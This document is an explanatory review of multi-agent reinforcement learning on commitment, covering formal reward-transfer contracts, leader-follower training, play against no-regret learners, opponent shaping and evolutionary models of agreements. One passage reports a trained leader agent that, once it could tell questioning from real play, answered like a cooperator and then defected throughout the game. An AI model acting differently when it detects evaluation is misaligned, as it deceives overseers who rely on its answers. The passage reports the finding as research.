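The result depends on subgame perfection, which rules out empty threats. Without it, Column could threaten to defect even under the 1.5 contract, and Row would then have no reason to propose the contract.

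The proof starts with an upper limit on what the proposer can get. Let *W* be the highest possible total reward, and let *vⱼ* be what agent *j* would get if the agents rejected the contract. Agent *j* will reject any contract that gives it less than *vⱼ*. The proposer can therefore get at most *W* minus the sum of the other agents' *vⱼ*.

The proposer can reach this limit with a forcing contract. The proposer picks a joint policy that achieves *W* and requires any agent that departs from it to make a payment large enough to deter departures. Each of the other agents also makes a signing payment equal to its gain from the contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *W* is -2 and Column would get -2 without a contract, so Row can get at most -2 - (-2) = 0. Row can get this by requiring Column to pay 1 for signing the 1.5 contract. Both then cooperate, and the signing payment leaves Row with 0 and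 Column with -2.

Column gets -2 whether it accepts or rejects. If it rejected, Row would have no best offer, just as a leader has no best commitment when its follower breaks ties against it, so rejection at the tie cannot be part of an equilibrium. In equilibrium the other players accept, and the proposer can reach its limit only if the total reward is *W*.

### What the theorem requires

A rich enough set contains every contract whose transfers stay within a limit of *R*/(1 - *γ*), where *R* is the largest reward an agent can gain or lose in one step and *γ* is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one. Christoffersen and colleagues used *γ* = 0.99 in their experiments, which makes the limit 100 times *R*. Their trained agents chose from a much narrower set, so the theorem does not guarantee the experimental results. In Cleanup, for example, a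 contract could transfer at most 0.2 in reward per piece of waste.

In general, the contract has to depend on every agent's action so that the right agent pays. It can instead depend on just the current and next states if deviations are detectable, meaning that the next state always reveals whether someone departed from the plan and who it was. In a grid game where the state includes every agent's position, for example, a wrong move shows up in the next state. These contracts need up to one entry per pair of states, so they are smaller only when there are more joint actions than states, although Christoffersen and colleagues present them as much smaller. The clearer advantage of these contracts is that nobody has to observe the actions.

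The theorem also assumes a single proposer. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), which contains the full proofs, reports that formal contracts of this kind still work if the same agent proposes repeatedly. With two proposers, however, one agent may use its contract to strengthen its position before the other proposes.

Suppose Row proposes a contract for the first round and Column proposes one for the second. Column will offer Row only what Row could get in the second round without a contract. In the first round, Row can choose between two plans. Plan A makes a total reward of 10 available in the second round, but Row would get only 1 without a contract. Plan B makes only 6 available, but Row would get 3 without a contract. If the plans are otherwise equal, Row prefers B, even though the total is 4 lower. Column would get 9 under A and 3 under B, so it would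 be willing to transfer more than 2 to Row in return for choosing A, but it can do so only if the set of contracts allows such a transfer.

The 2022 paper's example is less convincing. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Row keeps the right to propose only as long as Row cooperates and Column defects, so Row is supposed to keep proposing that outcome. But with the payoffs given, Row would do better to propose mutual cooperation once and then let Column take over proposing.

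### Who gets the gain

In the theorem's equilibrium, the proposer takes the whole gain from cooperation, and everyone else gets what they would have got without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues consider this harmless for a fleet of robots choosing locations, but clearly unfair in other settings. A designer can limit the transfers, though this may rule out the contracts with the highest total reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, forbidding signing payments does not reduce the total reward, because the 1.5 contract alone gives both players -1.

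Taking the whole gain is also risky for a proposer that is still learning. If Row asks Column for a signing payment of 0.95, Column accepts and Row gets -0.05, but if Row asks for 1.05, Column rejects the contract and Row gets -2. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that even slight errors can be devastating in a related setting, because the proposer's payoff jumps in the same way.

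In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) studied a proposer that offers several agents the same share of the reward they produce. They argue that a purely selfish proposer may learn to offer barely enough for the agents to accept, which gives the agents little reason to explore and improve. If the proposer learns too quickly, it may cut the share to zero before the agents have learned to reject bad offers. They therefore made the proposer learn more slowly than the agents and penalised it for unequal outcomes. In two test games, this penalty produced a stable and more equal distribution without reducing overall performance.

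### Learning what a contract is worth

Christoffersen and colleagues first trained agents to propose contracts, respond to proposals and play the game all at once, a method they call vanilla contracting. This is difficult because a contract's value depends on how agents behave under it. Early in training, both agents may still defect under the 1.5 contract. The payments then cancel out and each agent gets -2, so the contract appears to be worth nothing. The proposer may therefore stop offering it before the agents have learned to respond to its payments.

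Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA) trains agents to act under contracts before it trains them to negotiate contracts. In the first phase, which takes 90% of the training episodes, the environment imposes randomly chosen contracts. Each agent's policy receives the contract as an input, so the agent can learn to act differently under different contracts. In the second phase, the agents stop learning how to play and learn only which contracts to propose and accept. By then, the reward that follows a contract reflects trained behaviour. Christoffersen and colleagues describe the 90/10 split as arbitrary.

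MOCA also relaxes the rule that every agent must accept a contract. In the second phase, it samples two of the agents that did not propose and counts only their responses. With eight agents, the original rule requires seven to accept. If each accepted at random half the time, all seven would agree to less than 1% of proposals, while two sampled agents would both agree to 25%. Sampling therefore gives the proposer many more chances to observe contracts in force, but a contract can take effect during training even if most agents would have rejected it.

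The Algorithmic Alignment Lab's code release, *Formal Contracts for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, offers another way to choose a contract. After the first phase, a solver uses the agents' estimates of their future rewards to find the contract with the highest total reward among those they would all accept. This avoids the errors of a learning proposer, but the contract is then chosen to benefit the group rather than a selfish proposer.

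### The test games

Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents in five games. In each game, the researchers fixed the form of the contract in advance, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

| Game | Source of conflict | What the contract sets |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each agent gains by defecting | A payment for defecting, from 0 to the number of agents |
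| Public goods | An investment returns 1.2 times its value, but the whole group shares the return | A payment of 0 to 1.2 per unit not invested |
| Harvest | Apples grow back faster near other apples, so eating the last few in an area slows regrowth | A payment of 0 to 10 for eating an apple with few others nearby |
| Cleanup | Everyone benefits from a clean river, but cleaning earns nothing | A reward of 0 to 0.2 per piece of waste removed, which the other agents fund |
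| Emergency Merge | Cars block an ambulance on its way to a merge | A payment based on how far each car is behind the ambulance when it crosses |

Emergency Merge shows most clearly why agents may need payments. The ambulance loses 100 for every step it takes to pass the merge, while each car loses 1. If three cars each wait ten steps, they lose 30 in total, which is less than the ambulance gains by arriving one step earlier. But the cars get nothing from the ambulance's faster journey, so they would not agree to wait unless they were paid.

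The comparison methods were separate training (independent learning), gifting, vanilla contracting, and joint training, in which one controller chooses every agent's action to maximise total reward. Joint training has no conflict of interest, but it is not guaranteed to find the best result because the controller has to learn which joint actions are best, and eight agents with two actions each have 256 of them.

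### Results with 2, 4 and 8 agents

The results below are averages over five training runs and compare total reward at the end of training.

| Game | MOCA against separate training and gifting | MOCA against joint training | Vanilla contracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Much higher | Equal or higher | Also reached the best total |
| Public goods | Much higher | Lower, especially in larger groups | At least as good as joint training |
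| Harvest | Higher with 4 and 8 agents | Equal or higher with 4 and 8 agents | Fell short |
| Cleanup | Higher with 4 and 8 agents | Equal or higher with 4 and 8 agents | Fell short with 4 and 8 agents |
| Emergency Merge | Higher | About equal | About equal to MOCA |

With only two agents, contracts made less difference in Harvest and Cleanup. Joint training did about as well as MOCA in both games, as did separate training in Harvest. Christoffersen and colleagues explain that two agents rarely get in each other's way on such a large grid, so there is little conflict for a contract to resolve.

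The paper suggests that vanilla contracting does better than MOCA in the public goods game because the best behaviour is simply to invest everything. Agents can discover this early under a good contract, and focusing on that contract then helps. The range of contracts may also contribute. To want to invest, an agent needs a payment above 0.4 in a group of two, 0.7 in a group of four and 0.85 in a group of eight. If MOCA draws payments uniformly from 0 to 1.2, about two thirds of its contracts work for two agents, but fewer than a third work for eight.

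In the eight-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, a total reward close to the maximum does not show that everyone cooperated. If all eight cooperate, each gets 8, for a total of 64. If some defect, each defector gets 9 and each cooperator gets 0, so seven defectors and one cooperator have a total of 63. Under a contract with a payment between 1 and 8, this outcome is also an equilibrium, because the lone cooperator receives the payments and would lose them by defecting.

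The 2022 paper also tests Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without contracts, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Contracts outperformed separate training and gifting at all three group sizes, so they can also help agents coordinate on a good equilibrium that already exists.

Christoffersen and colleagues designed each contract by hand around a problem they already understood, so the agents did not have to work out what to put in it. In Harvest and Cleanup, the researchers also gave the agents selected information, such as the position of the nearest apple. The experiments show that selfish agents can find a useful transfer amount within a well-designed contract, but not that they could invent the contract themselves.

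### Larger sets of contracts

The original theorem required full observation and a set of contracts rich enough to punish every deviation, which practical experiments are unlikely to provide. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen et al., 2024), adds a theorem for less complete sets, showing that a richer set leads to a higher total reward even when agents see only part of the state.

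This gives designers a reason to offer more contracts, but agents then have more to explore. Contracts defined by a single number are easy to search but may not describe the behaviour that matters. Contracts with a separate payment for every state and action could describe almost any behaviour, but agents would rarely encounter the same one twice during training. *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, Christoffersen's master's-level account of the same framework, leaves scaling to larger groups as future work.

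### A conflicting result in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, MOCA was the reward-transfer method that ended in mutual defection, which it reached within a few iterations. They used the same payoffs as the 1.5 example. Christoffersen and colleagues reported full cooperation in a two-agent game that adds 3 to each of those payoffs, so a player's gain from defecting is 1 in both games.

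Zhu and colleagues' explanation, that MOCA lacked a specially chosen set of contracts, could account for the whole result. If their largest payment was below 1, defection remained the better choice under every contract, so no training method could have produced cooperation. Users of the released code could set the payments too low, because they have to specify the contract set and the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't among the code's ready-made games. Zhu and colleagues do not report the range of payments they used.

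If they used the original range of 0 to 2, the choice of contracts cannot be the explanation, since half of that range makes cooperation better. The agents would still have had to learn to treat different contracts differently. Cooperating changes an agent's reward by *t* - 1, and the average payment in that range is 1, so an agent that ignored the contract would gain nothing on average by cooperating. The proposer would also have little to guide it, because every payment below 1 leads to -2 and every payment above 1 leads to -1, so small changes to a payment of 0.5, for example, would make no difference.

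The training settings also differed. Zhu and colleagues used networks with two layers of 8 units and batches of 128, while Christoffersen and colleagues used two layers of 64 units and, when training proposals and responses, batches of 12,000 steps. Christoffersen and colleagues had found that processing this data in groups of 128 or 256 made performance much worse. Zhu and colleagues gave an exploration bonus to their own method and the mediator but not to MOCA, although Christoffersen and colleagues had succeeded without one. Both teams trained on roughly a million games or steps, so too little data is an unlikely cause.

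The conflicting result is therefore weak evidence against contracts that contain a payment above 1, but it shows how much MOCA can depend on its designer's choices. Repeating Zhu and colleagues' experiment with payments from 0 to 2, first with their settings and then with the original settings, would distinguish between the two explanations.

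## Agents that learn to lead, follow or shape other learners

An agent can have the effect of a committed leader without a formal device if its policy stays fixed while others adapt to it. In the Up-and-Down game above, suppose Row plays Down in every round, and Column is a program that tries both actions and shifts towards the one with the higher payoff. Against Down, Right gives Column a higher payoff than Left, so Column settles on Right, and Row gets 3 per round instead of its equilibrium payoff of 2. Column doesn't need to know that Row is committed, but Row must keep playing Down long enough for Column to learn to play Right.

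A policy that changes slowly has a similar effect. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) considers a decision-maker who classifies people, and people who change their behaviour in response. The decision-maker can become the leader or the follower by changing how often it updates its rule. In some of the paper's examples, both sides do better when the people lead.

However, Row may gain by breaking its commitment. Once Column has settled on Right, Row can switch to Up and get 4 per round until Column relearns, then 2 per round. If relearning takes 100 rounds, Row gains 100 in total compared with staying at Down, then loses 1 in every later round, so an impatient Row would switch. Experimenters usually prevent this by freezing one agent's policy or updating it rarely.

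### Playing against a no-regret learner

An algorithm's regret is the difference between what it earned and what its best single action would have earned over the same rounds. A no-regret learner's average regret per round approaches zero however its opponent plays. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that a player facing such a learner can get arbitrarily close to the leader's payoff from the one-shot game. They assume that none of the learner's actions can be replaced by a mixture of its other actions that always does at least as well.

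The proof uses the same small adjustment that guards against an unhelpful follower. If Row plays Down 51% of the time, Left earns Column 0.02 less than Right on average. So if Column's total regret is *R*, it can play Left in at most 50*R* rounds. Since *R* grows more slowly than the number of rounds, Column eventually plays Right almost all the time.

This can take many rounds. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) bounds the average regret of a standard algorithm that shifts probability towards actions with high past payoffs. With *k* actions, *n* rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the average regret is at most 2√(ln *k*/*n*), which is about 0.017 for two actions and 10,000 rounds. Against the 51% mixture, Column could still play Left in up to 83% of rounds, so Row would be guaranteed only about 1.8 per round. If Row plays Down 60% of the time, Left gives Column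 0.2 less than its other action does. Column can then play Left in at most 8% of rounds, and Row is guaranteed about 3.2. In a short game, Row should therefore make the reply it wants clearly better for Column.

The result also holds for learners with private information. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) finds that, under mild conditions, the leader can secure its payoff by playing the same mixed strategy every round. The guarantee is weaker with several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the leader gets less than it would if the learners played a Nash equilibrium in response to its commitment. The leader is guaranteed only the payoff it would get if they played a correlated equilibrium.

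### Getting more than the leader's payoff

Deng and colleagues also identified three cases in which the leader cannot do better than its one-shot payoff. In the first, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. In the second, the learner has only two actions, so Row can't average more than 3.5 in the Up-and-Down game. The third involves learners with a stronger guarantee. The following game, which is Deng and colleagues' example with one small payoff set to 0.01, helps to explain this case.

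| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 0, 0.01 | -2, -1 | -2, 0 |
| Row plays Bottom | 0, -1 | -2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Row's best commitment is worth 0. If Row plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle and Row gets -2. If Row plays Bottom half the time or less, Row averages at most 0 whatever the learner does.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. Row plays Top for the first 500 rounds. The learner plays Left, whose total reaches 5, while Right's total stays at 0 and Middle's falls to -500. Row then switches to Bottom. Left's total drops below zero within six rounds, but Middle's needs all 500 remaining rounds to get back to zero. The learner therefore plays Right for the rest of the game, and Row gets 2 each time, averaging almost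 1 over the whole game. Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against any "mean-based" learner, which nearly always chooses the action with the best past record. Many common no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

The learner finishes with almost no regret, since no single action would have earned more than about 0 in total. But whenever it played Right in the second half, Middle would have earned 1 more. Swap regret measures such missed gains as how much more the learner would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. If the learner's average swap regret approaches zero, the leader can't get more than its one-shot payoff. Hartline describes a method that converts any no-regret algorithm into one with this stronger guarantee.

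Row earns the extra payoff in this game by predicting how the learner will react to past payoffs, not through commitment. A follower who knew Row's whole plan would play Left and then Middle, leaving Row with 0 per round and then -2.

A follower that plans ahead is harder to exploit and may hide its preferences from a leader trying to learn them. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that a leader can still gain by learning about such a follower over repeated play, and that commitment explains only part of the gain.

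### Training a leader against a trained follower

In a Markov game, the leader usually has to learn what to commit to, because computing the best commitment is too hard. In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022) require that the follower reach its best response to each leader policy before the leader's rewards count. A designer could retrain the follower after every change to the leader, but this is slow.

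Gerstgrasser and Parkes instead trained one follower that could respond to any leader. In their repeated matrix games, the leader remembers only the previous round, so its whole policy consists of its actions in five situations: the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the first phase of training, the follower plays against randomly generated leaders. It sees what the leader would do in each situation and learns the best reply. In the second phase, only the leader learns. Each episode starts with the leader giving its action for all five situations, and then the two agents play ten rounds.

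In 12 games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader's reward reached or came very close to the theoretical maximum after about 50,000 training steps. An earlier method reportedly achieved similar rewards after 1.28 billion steps. Another method, which retrained the follower each time, needed at least 500,000 steps and had not converged in most of the harder games after 2 million.

They also tested the method on a modified version of the video game Space Invaders. One player receives bullets and can sell them to the other. The seller earns 0.1 for each hit they make and the buyer earns 1, so both can gain from a sale. Prices can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A seller who leads should charge 0.75, the highest price that leaves the buyer a profit, while a buyer who leads should refuse to pay more than 0.25. The agents learned the best strategy in both cases, and the leader took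 most of the gain.

The leader's training episodes have to include the questions. Suppose the leader plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A follower that immediately gives its best response may always cooperate, so the leader never learns that its readiness to retaliate secures that cooperation. Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved that two standard reinforcement-learning methods can fail for this reason. When the questions are part of the episode, the leader's answers about retaliation affect its later reward.

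This setup works only if the leader behaves the same way during the questions and the game. In another test, Gerstgrasser and Parkes gave the leader an extra input that indicated whether it was answering questions or playing the game. The leader learned to answer like a tit-for-tat player, which led the follower to cooperate, and the leader then defected throughout the game. The original leader played the way it had answered because it couldn't distinguish the questions from the game, and nothing else in its training rewarded that consistency.

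### Newer leader-follower methods

In the mediated games of Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, everyone already knows the follower's best response, so each agent learns only how to lead. When it evaluates an action, it includes the rewards it will receive as a follower before it next leads. Agents and mediator take turns updating, so each learns while the others stay fixed, although simultaneous updates usually gave similar results. In a game where two people want to go out together but prefer different events, a permanent leader gets 2 per round and the follower 1, while alternating the lead gives each an average of 1.5.

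Large neural networks make it harder to train a follower to its best response. In *CoNav-UAV* (2026), an aerial navigation system, the leader is a vision-language model with fixed weights that adapts through written guidelines, and the follower is another large model that carries out its instructions. Updates alternate between the two because the follower has limited ability and must be trained on the current leader's instructions. This approach is practical, but it does not meet Gerstgrasser and Parkes's first requirement. Alternating updates may also never settle. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) notes that policies learned in such games can cycle instead of reaching an equilibrium.

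### Shaping how the other side learns

In opponent shaping, an agent tries to influence the follower's learning while it is under way, instead of waiting for the follower to finish adapting, as in leader-follower training. The best-known method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

Let *x* and *y* be single numbers that describe Row's and Column's policies, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be their expected payoffs. Write *δ* for Row's learning rate and *η* for the learning rate that Row assumes Column has. The two update rules are:

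- a naive learner changes *x* by *δ* × ∂*V*₁/∂*x*;
- a LOLA learner changes *x* by *δ* × (∂*V*₁/∂*x* + *η* × ∂*V*₁/∂*y* × ∂²*V*₂/∂*x*∂*y*).

The extra term multiplies how much Row gains from a change in Column's policy by how much Row can affect Column's next update. For neural networks, the same rule uses vectors and matrices.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA's extra term is zero. Column loses 1 by cooperating whatever Row does, so Row cannot change the direction of Column's learning. Two LOLA learners would defect, as naive learners do.

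Repetition changes this because Row can respond to Column's last move. Suppose Row's probability of cooperating is *r* higher after Column cooperates than after Column defects. Cooperating once lowers Column's payoff by 1 now and raises its average payoff in the next round by 2*r*. With Foerster and colleagues' discount factor of 0.96, the gain outweighs the loss if *r* is above about 0.52. Row can therefore steer Column towards cooperation by reciprocating more strongly, and the extra term rewards Row for doing so.

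Foerster and colleagues tested this with the same payoffs as above. The table shows average payoffs per round when the agents could calculate their gradients exactly.

| Row's learning rule | Column's learning rule | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | -1.99 | -1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | -1.28 | -1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | -1.04 | -1.04 |
| LOLA that expects a LOLA opponent | LOLA | -1.17 | -1.14 |

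Each player does better by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whether the other player uses naive learning or LOLA. Expecting the other player to use LOLA brought no further gain. In a separate set of 50 runs, pairs of LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. This fell to 66% when they had to estimate their gradients from sampled games.

LOLA also worked with neural networks in the Coin Game, where an agent gains 1 point for collecting any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin was its colour. LOLA agents chose their own colour about 80% of the time, while naive learners took coins indiscriminately.

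### Separating commitment from repetition

Cooperation between two LOLA learners is not evidence that they can commit to a strategy. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no fixed end, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if they care enough about the future, so neither needs a commitment to keep playing that way. LOLA helps learners reach this equilibrium, which naive learners usually fail to do.

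In the Up-and-Down game, Row gains by holding its policy fixed, without threatening or rewarding Column. But a fixed policy does not help in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

When one player leads in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, commitment mainly affects how the players divide the gains. Suppose Row cooperates 70% of the time after Column cooperates and never after Column defects. Column gets about -1.6 per round by always cooperating and -2 by always defecting, so it learns to cooperate, and Row gets about -0.7. This kind of strategy, called extortion, depends on Row keeping its policy until Column learns to cooperate, even though both players do badly while Column defects.

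Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, trained a shaping agent that did this to a naive learner. The shaper averaged -0.73 and the learner -1.98, almost as low as under mutual defection. Nearly all the benefit went to the player who could commit, as it does to the proposer of a reward-transfer contract.

### When the other side shapes back or does not learn

LOLA assumes that the other player is a naive learner, which adapts without trying to shape its opponent. *COLA* (2022) points out that this makes two LOLA agents inconsistent, because each is trying to shape the other. The mistake does little harm in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where both benefit from mutual cooperation, but more in Chicken, where each does best if the other swerves.

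Let *x* and *y* now be the probabilities that Row and Column go straight in the earlier Chicken game. If Column always goes straight, a naive Row learns to swerve, because ∂*V*₁/∂*x* is 1 - 10 = -9. LOLA adds *η* × (10 + 100*x*), which is 110*η* when Row is also going straight. If *η* is above about 0.08, the total is positive and Row keeps going straight. The added term assumes that Column will learn to swerve, but Column's policy is fixed. If Column is also a LOLA learner and starts with the same policy as Row, both learn to go straight and lose 10 in every game.

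Levi and colleagues show that LOLA and several related methods approximate the strategy of a Stackelberg leader. The methods differ mainly in how they predict the follower's response. LOLA, for example, simulates one learning step, while another method, the Good Shepherd, simulates many. Because these methods make an agent act like a leader, two agents that use them can fall into a commitment race. In Levi and colleagues' version of Chicken, two shaping agents each ended with -100, the payoff for a crash.

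*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) had already attributed LOLA's failure to stay at some equilibria to its assumption that the opponent will respond. It introduced SOS, which mixes LOLA with a rule that anticipates the opponent's next step without trying to influence it. Levi and colleagues instead let each agent choose what to maximise while shaping: its own payoff, the lower of the two payoffs, or equality between them. The agent learns over many episodes which objective brings it the most reward. Against a naive learner in Chicken, it chose its own payoff and did as well as before. Against another agent of the same kind, it switched to the other two objectives and avoided the crash. But the agents had to start over repeatedly to learn this, which real opponents may not allow.

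### Who the agents train with

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain why shaping can also lead to cooperation. Their agents watch a partner over many episodes and learn how their own actions affect the partner's learning updates. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they learned to extort naive partners. When two agents trained this way met, each pressured the other to cooperate, which moved both towards full cooperation.

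Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Naive partners reward an agent for moving away from defection, and learning-aware partners make extortion less profitable. According to Meulemans and colleagues, LOLA combines these influences when it looks only a few steps ahead, because the learner it imagines still resembles the real opponent. With many steps, the imagined learner becomes too easy to exploit, so LOLA agents try to extort each other and both do badly.

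Later methods make different assumptions about the other agent. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes LOQA as assuming that the opponent is more likely to choose actions it expects to bring high rewards, and that those expectations depend on the shaper's policy. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) adapts Advantage Alignment, a simpler method built on LOQA's ideas, to language models. The paper reports that ordinary training made the models greedy, while the adapted method taught them to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors, even against agents trained to exploit them.

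An assumption about how another agent learns can work like a commitment, but only if it is correct. Some versions of LOLA need the opponent's exact parameters. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, note that the opponent would have to prove it was running the parameters it reported, and that a third party certifying this could take a bribe to lie. LOLA can instead estimate the parameters from behaviour, but in the Coin Game this reduced the share of coins agents picked up that were their own colour from about 80% to 60%.

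Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed the need to specify a learning rule in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents used sequence models, which can adapt to a partner during a game without changing their weights. Each agent played half of its 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. It wasn't told which it faced, so it had to work out its partner's strategy during the game and respond. Adapting in this way made it open to extortion. When two agents that had learned to extort such a partner played each other, they moved each other towards cooperation.

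In this setup, each agent adapts quickly within a game, which makes it a follower, and changes its weights slowly across games, which makes it a leader. Both training algorithms that Weis and colleagues tested led to cooperation. But the agents ended in mutual defection if they were told whom they were facing or were trained only against another learner. Designers who use this method don't have to predict how a partner learns, but they must choose training partners that make adaptation worthwhile.

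## Evolutionary simulations and experiments with people

In most of the training environments described so far, agents can make commitments without losing reward, and they cannot break them. In everyday life, people pay lawyers to draw up agreements, decline to sign them, and sometimes sign and then cheat. Evolutionary simulations can include all of these behaviors with little computation, because they follow a population of simple strategies instead of training neural networks. Experiments with people include some of these behaviors and also test whether people act as equilibrium theory predicts.

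### Paying for an agreement

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) studied how agreements spread among players who copy whoever is doing well. In its numerical example, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma above with 2 added to every payoff, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0.

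Before the game, a player can propose that both cooperate, at a cost *a* for arranging the deal. A partner who accepts and then defects owes the proposer compensation *k*. If the partner refuses, they don't play and both get 0. The model has five strategies:

- Proposers offer a deal, cooperate if the other player accepts, and otherwise refuse to play.
- Cooperators accept any deal and always cooperate, but never propose.
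- Defectors refuse every deal and always defect.
- Fake committers accept deals and then defect.
- Free-riders accept deals and keep them, but never propose one, and they defect when there is no deal.

With the paper's compensation of 4 and an arrangement cost of 0.4, a proposer's encounters turn out as follows.

| Partner | What happens | Proposer gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another proposer | Both cooperate, and each pays for the deal half the time | 0.8 | 0.8 |
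| Cooperator | Accepts and cooperates | 0.6 | 1 |
| Free-rider | Accepts and cooperates | 0.6 | 1 |
| Fake committer | Accepts, defects and pays compensation | 2.6 | -2 |
| Defector | Refuses, so there is no game | 0 | 0 |

Compensation of 4 is so generous that a proposer earns more from a cheat than from an honest partner.

Players occasionally compare their average payoff with someone else's and may copy that person's strategy. Payoff differences affect copying only weakly. A player who meets someone earning 1 more copies them about 52% of the time, but small advantages add up over many comparisons. With the payoffs in the table, a single proposer has about a 2.2% chance of eventually converting a population of 99 defectors, compared with 1% if everyone copied at random. A single defector has about a 0.04% chance of converting 99 proposers.

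### When commitment spreads

Proposers lose to free-riders if deals cost too much to arrange, and to fake committers if the compensation is too small. Han and colleagues test for this by asking which of two strategies would earn more in a population split evenly between them. The more successful one is called risk-dominant, and it is more likely to take over from the other than the reverse. If *b* is the benefit of receiving cooperation and *c* is the cost of giving it, proposers are risk-dominant over all three exploiting strategies when:

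- *a* is less than 2(*b* - *c*)/3;
- *k* is more than *c* + 3*a*/4.

The limit on *a*, the cost of arranging a deal, comes from the free-riders. A proposer gets *b* - *c* - *a*/2 from another proposer and *b* - *c* - *a* from a free-rider, while a free-rider gets *b* - *c* from a proposer and nothing from another free-rider. The proposer's two payoffs add up to more than the free-rider's only if *b* - *c* exceeds 3*a*/2. In the numerical case, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so *a* must be less than about 0.67. If *a* is 0.4, the compensation must be above 1.3.

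Raising the compensation far beyond its threshold makes little difference, so the arrangement cost matters most. When this cost is low, the simulated population consists entirely of proposers most of the time. As the cost passes the limit, free-riders take over, followed by defectors.

Even under these conditions, a population of proposers is not stable. A lone free-rider among proposers gets 1 while each of them gets 0.8, so its strategy should spread. In a very large population with only these two strategies, they would balance at three proposers to every free-rider. Cooperation would still be high, because players would defect only when two free-riders met, which is about 6% of encounters. Han and colleagues exclude lasting mixtures like this one by assuming that new strategies appear so rarely that one takes over before the next arrives. They find cycles in which cooperators, who never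 pay for a deal, replace proposers, the exploiting strategies replace cooperators, and proposers replace the exploiters.

*When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* finds that free-riders, who accept deals without proposing them, help proposers isolate defectors in one-off games but exploit proposers in repeated ones.

The model also covers unreliable enforcement. As with other uncertain penalties, the average payment must exceed the threshold. With the numbers above, compensation of 4 is enough if at least a third of cheats pay, while compensation of 2 requires about two thirds to pay.

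Han and colleagues compared these agreements with costly punishment, in which players give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors without a prior deal. Punishment had to reduce the defector's payoff by about 14 to produce as much cooperation at a similarly small cost. Agreements also protect players from unjustified punishment, since only someone who has accepted a deal can owe anything. But punishment works better when the cost is high, because it also applies to players who would otherwise free-ride on other people's deals.

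### Who pays and who joins

Proposers can counter free-riders by asking their partners to pay half the arrangement cost and refusing to play with anyone who won't. This triples the highest workable arrangement cost, from 0.67 to 2 in the example, and lowers the compensation needed. When the arrangement cost is close to zero, proposers who pay all of it do slightly better, because asking for a share deters some partners.

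Players can also save money by skipping the deal when their partner already seems trustworthy. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* finds that this helps most when deals are expensive. A player who demands too much certainty before skipping a deal pays for unnecessary ones, while one who demands too little gets exploited.

Lowering the cost of arranging an agreement can reduce cooperation. In *Words are not Wind* (2023), public joint commitments affect players' reputations, and cooperation reached nearly 90% when players perceived each other's behaviour without error. But it fell somewhat when the arrangement cost was very low compared with the benefit of cooperation. Some strategies in this model enter an agreement only to trick the other player into cooperating, and a low arrangement cost makes the trick less costly. In Han and colleagues' model,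 compensation removes the profit from this trick, so a low arrangement cost does no harm.

These models also need enough players to join. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) points out that earlier work on incentives focused on making people keep agreements and neglected getting them to sign. It argues that an institution trying to promote cooperation should treat the two as equally important. In Moll-Elsborg and colleagues' simulations, a high penalty similarly stopped countries from making ambitious promises.

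In repeated games, a player may also break an agreement by mistake. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues found in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (2015) that players whose agreement has failed tend to take revenge by defecting in the remaining rounds. Agreements can survive even frequent mistakes if players can apologize sincerely enough, which in this model means that the apologizer gives up enough payoff.

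### Coordination and larger groups

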